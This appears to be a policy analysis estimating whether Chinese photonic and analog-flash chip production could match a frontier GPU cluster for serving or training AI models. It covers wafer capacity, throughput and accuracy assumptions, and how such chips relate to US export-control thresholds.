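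In June 2025 CHIPX, a photonics institute of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, opened a pilot line in Wuxi for thin-film lithium niobate chips. It can process 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, each with room for about 350 chips (The Quantum Insider's *China’s New Photonic Quantum Chip Promises 1,000-Fold Gains for Complex Computing Tasks* (2025)). That is the same area as 250 wafers of 300 mm a month. MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips* describes it as a research line with more capacity than similar lines in Europe.

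The line could supply a reference cluster in under three months or in more than a century, depending on the density assumed. The lithium niobate processor of Ou and colleagues has a calculated density of 0.0175 TOPS per square millimetre of modulators. At that density, the modulators would fill 1.46 million six-inch wafers, or 121 years of the line's output. At the projected 10 TOPS/mm², they would fill about 2,500 wafers.

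The closest Chinese match for Lightmatter's silicon design is a production line that Suzhou Xingyue Photonics began building in March 2026. gmt8press' *The country's first 8-inch production line for silicon-based photonic chips* (2026) reports a 90 nm process, a first-phase investment of 1.2 billion yuan and a plan to start operating by the end of the year. It doesn't give the line's wafer capacity. To make the photonic chips for one reference cluster in a year, the line would need to process about 22,000 eight-inch wafers a month.

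Its intended product is instead optical modules that carry data between machines at 1.6 and 3.2 terabits per second. Demand for such parts is strong. TSMC, UMC, GlobalFoundries and Tower are adding silicon-photonics capacity for data-centre links, according to TrendForce, and Zhao listed optical transceiver parts among the chips in short supply at SMIC. Makers of photonic processors would have to outbid the makers of these links, who already have paying customers, for the same wafers.

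### Flash lines

Flash is the exception, because China makes it in volume. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) runs two factories with a combined capacity of about 200,000 wafers a month. A third should reach 50,000 a month by 2027, and the company plans two more (Evertiq's *YMTC plans new fabs to boost capacity amid rising US-China tensions* (2026), citing Reuters sources). The Korea Herald's *China's YMTC closes in on NAND leaders as Korea moves upmarket* reports a lower output of 1.77 million wafers for 2025, or about 148,000 a month, and says both factories are full.

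The middle case needs 95,000 flash wafers, about two months of the third factory's planned 2027 output if it made nothing else. The low case needs 15,000.

The technology also suits Chinese equipment. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* explains that flash gains capacity by adding layers, which shifts the difficulty from lithography to etching, deposition and wafer bonding, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. YMTC already bonds logic to memory in its products. The IBM and Micron prototype also has logic bonded to memory, but it uses a custom flash wafer and has analog converters on the logic side, and YMTC has announced nothing of that kind. YMTC would also need a partner for the logic, and it still depends on imported lithography machines.

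### Serving models

Comparing peak throughputs underrates chips that keep their weights in place, because GPUs reach only a small part of their peak when generating text. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token. At two operations per weight, the 1,850 tokens a second that DeepSeek reported for each H800 took about 140 TOPS, roughly 7% of the H800's dense 8-bit peak.

If B200s also ran at 7%, the reference cluster would produce about 300 million tokens a second with Mistral Large 4, enough for 6 million people at 50 tokens a second each. One copy of that model takes 248 flash dies, which can produce between 58,000 and 1.1 million tokens a second, depending on how well the converters avoid idle experts. Matching the cluster would therefore take 275 to 5,200 copies. With 28 nm logic and middle-case yield, those copies would need 3,400 to 64,000 logic wafers and the same number of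 flash wafers, compared with 95,000 of each to match the cluster's peak.

Existing factories could meet the lower figure, but it assumes nearly perfect scheduling of the experts and leaves out the attention products. It also assumes that a large language model still works with a 4% error in every matrix product, which no one has tested on the prototype.

Lightmatter's processor doesn't gain in the same way because it reads its weights from ordinary memory, so a large model would slow it down much as it slows down a GPU. The photonic chips are better suited to smaller and more specialised jobs, such as image recognition, optimisation problems and other tasks where a fast answer matters more than a large model.

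### Training models

Flash can't be used to train a model, because training changes every weight at every step and flash is slow to rewrite. To store new weights, the IBM and Micron team erases a whole block and then programs the cells one by one. Other analog memories can be rewritten faster, but they wear out.

Lightmatter's weights are electronic and easy to change, so training is possible in principle. If its 16-bit format were as good as the B200's, 17 Lightmatter processors would match one GPU, and matching the cluster would take 1.7 million processors. Lightmatter's poor results on language questions make that equivalence doubtful.

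Digital chips made on old processes can train models, but inefficiently. At 16 bits, Groq's first processor runs at about a quarter of its 8-bit speed, while the B200 runs at half. If a 28 nm chip slowed down as much as Groq's, the middle case would double to 80,000 wafers and about 1,250 MW, seven times the power of the B200 cluster. The nearly 10 million chips would also have to exchange gradients, and no one has trained a model on anywhere near that many chips.

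### Who expects a bypass to work

The review *What is next for LLMs?* makes the most favourable published claim, that the best photonic systems already beat electronic ones by orders of magnitude in energy efficiency and compute density. Its table lists the Nvidia GPU at 0.16 TOPS/mm² and 0.63 TOPS/W. The B200 has about 18 times that density and 7 times that efficiency, so much of the claimed lead disappears against current hardware. The photonic figures also come from chips whose area was counted in very different ways.

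Narayanan and colleagues expect analog flash to suit specialised chips that run the large fixed layers of language models, which would leave DRAM free for the attention data. They see uses "from the edge to the cloud". This fits the wafer estimate for serving models, but they do not discuss replacing GPUs in general.

Lightmatter also argues that photonic processors could become commercially viable, especially for models that run at 4 bits. In the same article, its founder says that today's problem is connecting millions of chips and that the company is "fully committed" to solving it. A company with the best measured photonic processor would be unlikely to focus on something else if it expected that processor to compete with GPUs soon.

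In China the argument for these chips is strategic. According to MERICS, Beijing began investing in alternative chip materials and designs in the late 2010s to get around restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The Shanghai laboratory that opened in June 2026 is part of this effort. Jiang writes that it covers chip architectures, the integration of photonics with silicon, optical components, algorithms and commercial applications. That is nearly the whole chain from device to product, which suggests the work is at an early stage. The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, also warns that fundamental scientific problems remain.

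Lightelligence, the laboratory's industrial partner, has money to work on them. Its shares rose about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April, according to Stan. It claims to be the first company to deploy hybrid optical and electronic computing on a large scale, but matching the throughput of one B200 takes 141 of its newest optical cores.

Doubts about frontier scale come mostly from people who build these systems. Zhu and colleagues, who design photonic accelerators, write that it remains unclear when and how optical computing gives a lasting system-level advantage. They call the steep rise in energy use with precision a wall, though they expect better designs than the ones they simulated. Wei Shaojun similarly thinks the lack of advanced processes sets the ultimate limit, even for digital chips.

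The estimates support doubts about using photonic and analog chips for frontier training, but they don't settle whether these chips could serve models. A flash system serving one or a few large models would need a plausible number of wafers, though its accuracy on language models is untested. As a general replacement for GPUs, the 28 nm digital chip needs a tenth of the silicon of the photonic one, so a state trying to match a frontier cluster with old factories would do better to build digital chips and more power stations.

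### Consequences for export controls

Most of these chips would fall outside the US control thresholds. A flash die of 800 mm² with 14 nm logic, filled with circuits like the prototype's, would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 3,700 and a density of 4.7. That would put it in the lower band of the US rule if the maker sells it for data centres. With 28 nm logic, the same die would have a TPP of about 1,500 and no area that counts towards density, so the rule would not cover it. TeMPO's projected chip, at 369 TOPS and 6 bits, would have a TPP of 2,200 and would also fall outside the rule if made on a planar process.

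At measured densities this gap matters little, because the chips that escape the rule need 10 to 110 times as much silicon. It would matter a lot if a working chip confirmed the projected densities. Regulators could then close the gap by counting planar silicon in the density measure, though this would also cover many ordinary chips. Alternatively, they could set the threshold on a data centre's total performance, which doesn't depend on how many chips provide it.

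For chips made in China, equipment controls matter more than export thresholds. The 28 nm and flash routes both use imported deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. In April 2026, US lawmakers proposed further limits on chipmaking equipment, which Tom's Hardware says could extend to the machines YMTC relies on. Photonic chips would be less exposed because their features are wider. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment claims that its dry lithography machines have already processed more than 10 million wafers at Chinese chipmakers, according to Global Times.

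In the near term, chip licensing can add more computing capacity than any photonic or analog programme. About 227,000 H200s would match the reference cluster at 8 bits. If the 879,000 chips licensed by May 2026 had all been H200s and had reached their buyers, they would have matched nearly four reference clusters.

### Signs of a bypass

The clearest sign of photonic processors being built at this scale would be more photonic wafer capacity than optical links need. At Lightmatter's density, building one reference cluster a year would take about 10,000 photonic wafers (300 mm) a month. An announced line of that size, or processors taking a large share of the Suzhou line's output, would be hard to explain otherwise.

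For flash, the equivalent sign would be a YMTC product or customer order that bonds analog converters to memory, since ordinary flash doesn't need them. Orders for thousands of high-resolution converters per chip, or for lasers with a combined output in the megawatt range, would be similar evidence. Lightmatter's design would need 5.5 MW of light to match the reference cluster.

Technical results would appear before factories did. A photonic or analog chip made on a process of 28 nm or older would match the digital chip of 2015 if its whole-chip density exceeded 0.3 TOPS/mm² at 8 bits. An independent test of a large language model on such hardware would show whether the model stays accurate. In the middle case, a photonic copy of the reference cluster would fill about 54,000 racks and draw 465 MW. Satellite images and grid connections would reveal a site that large, but not which chips it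 held.
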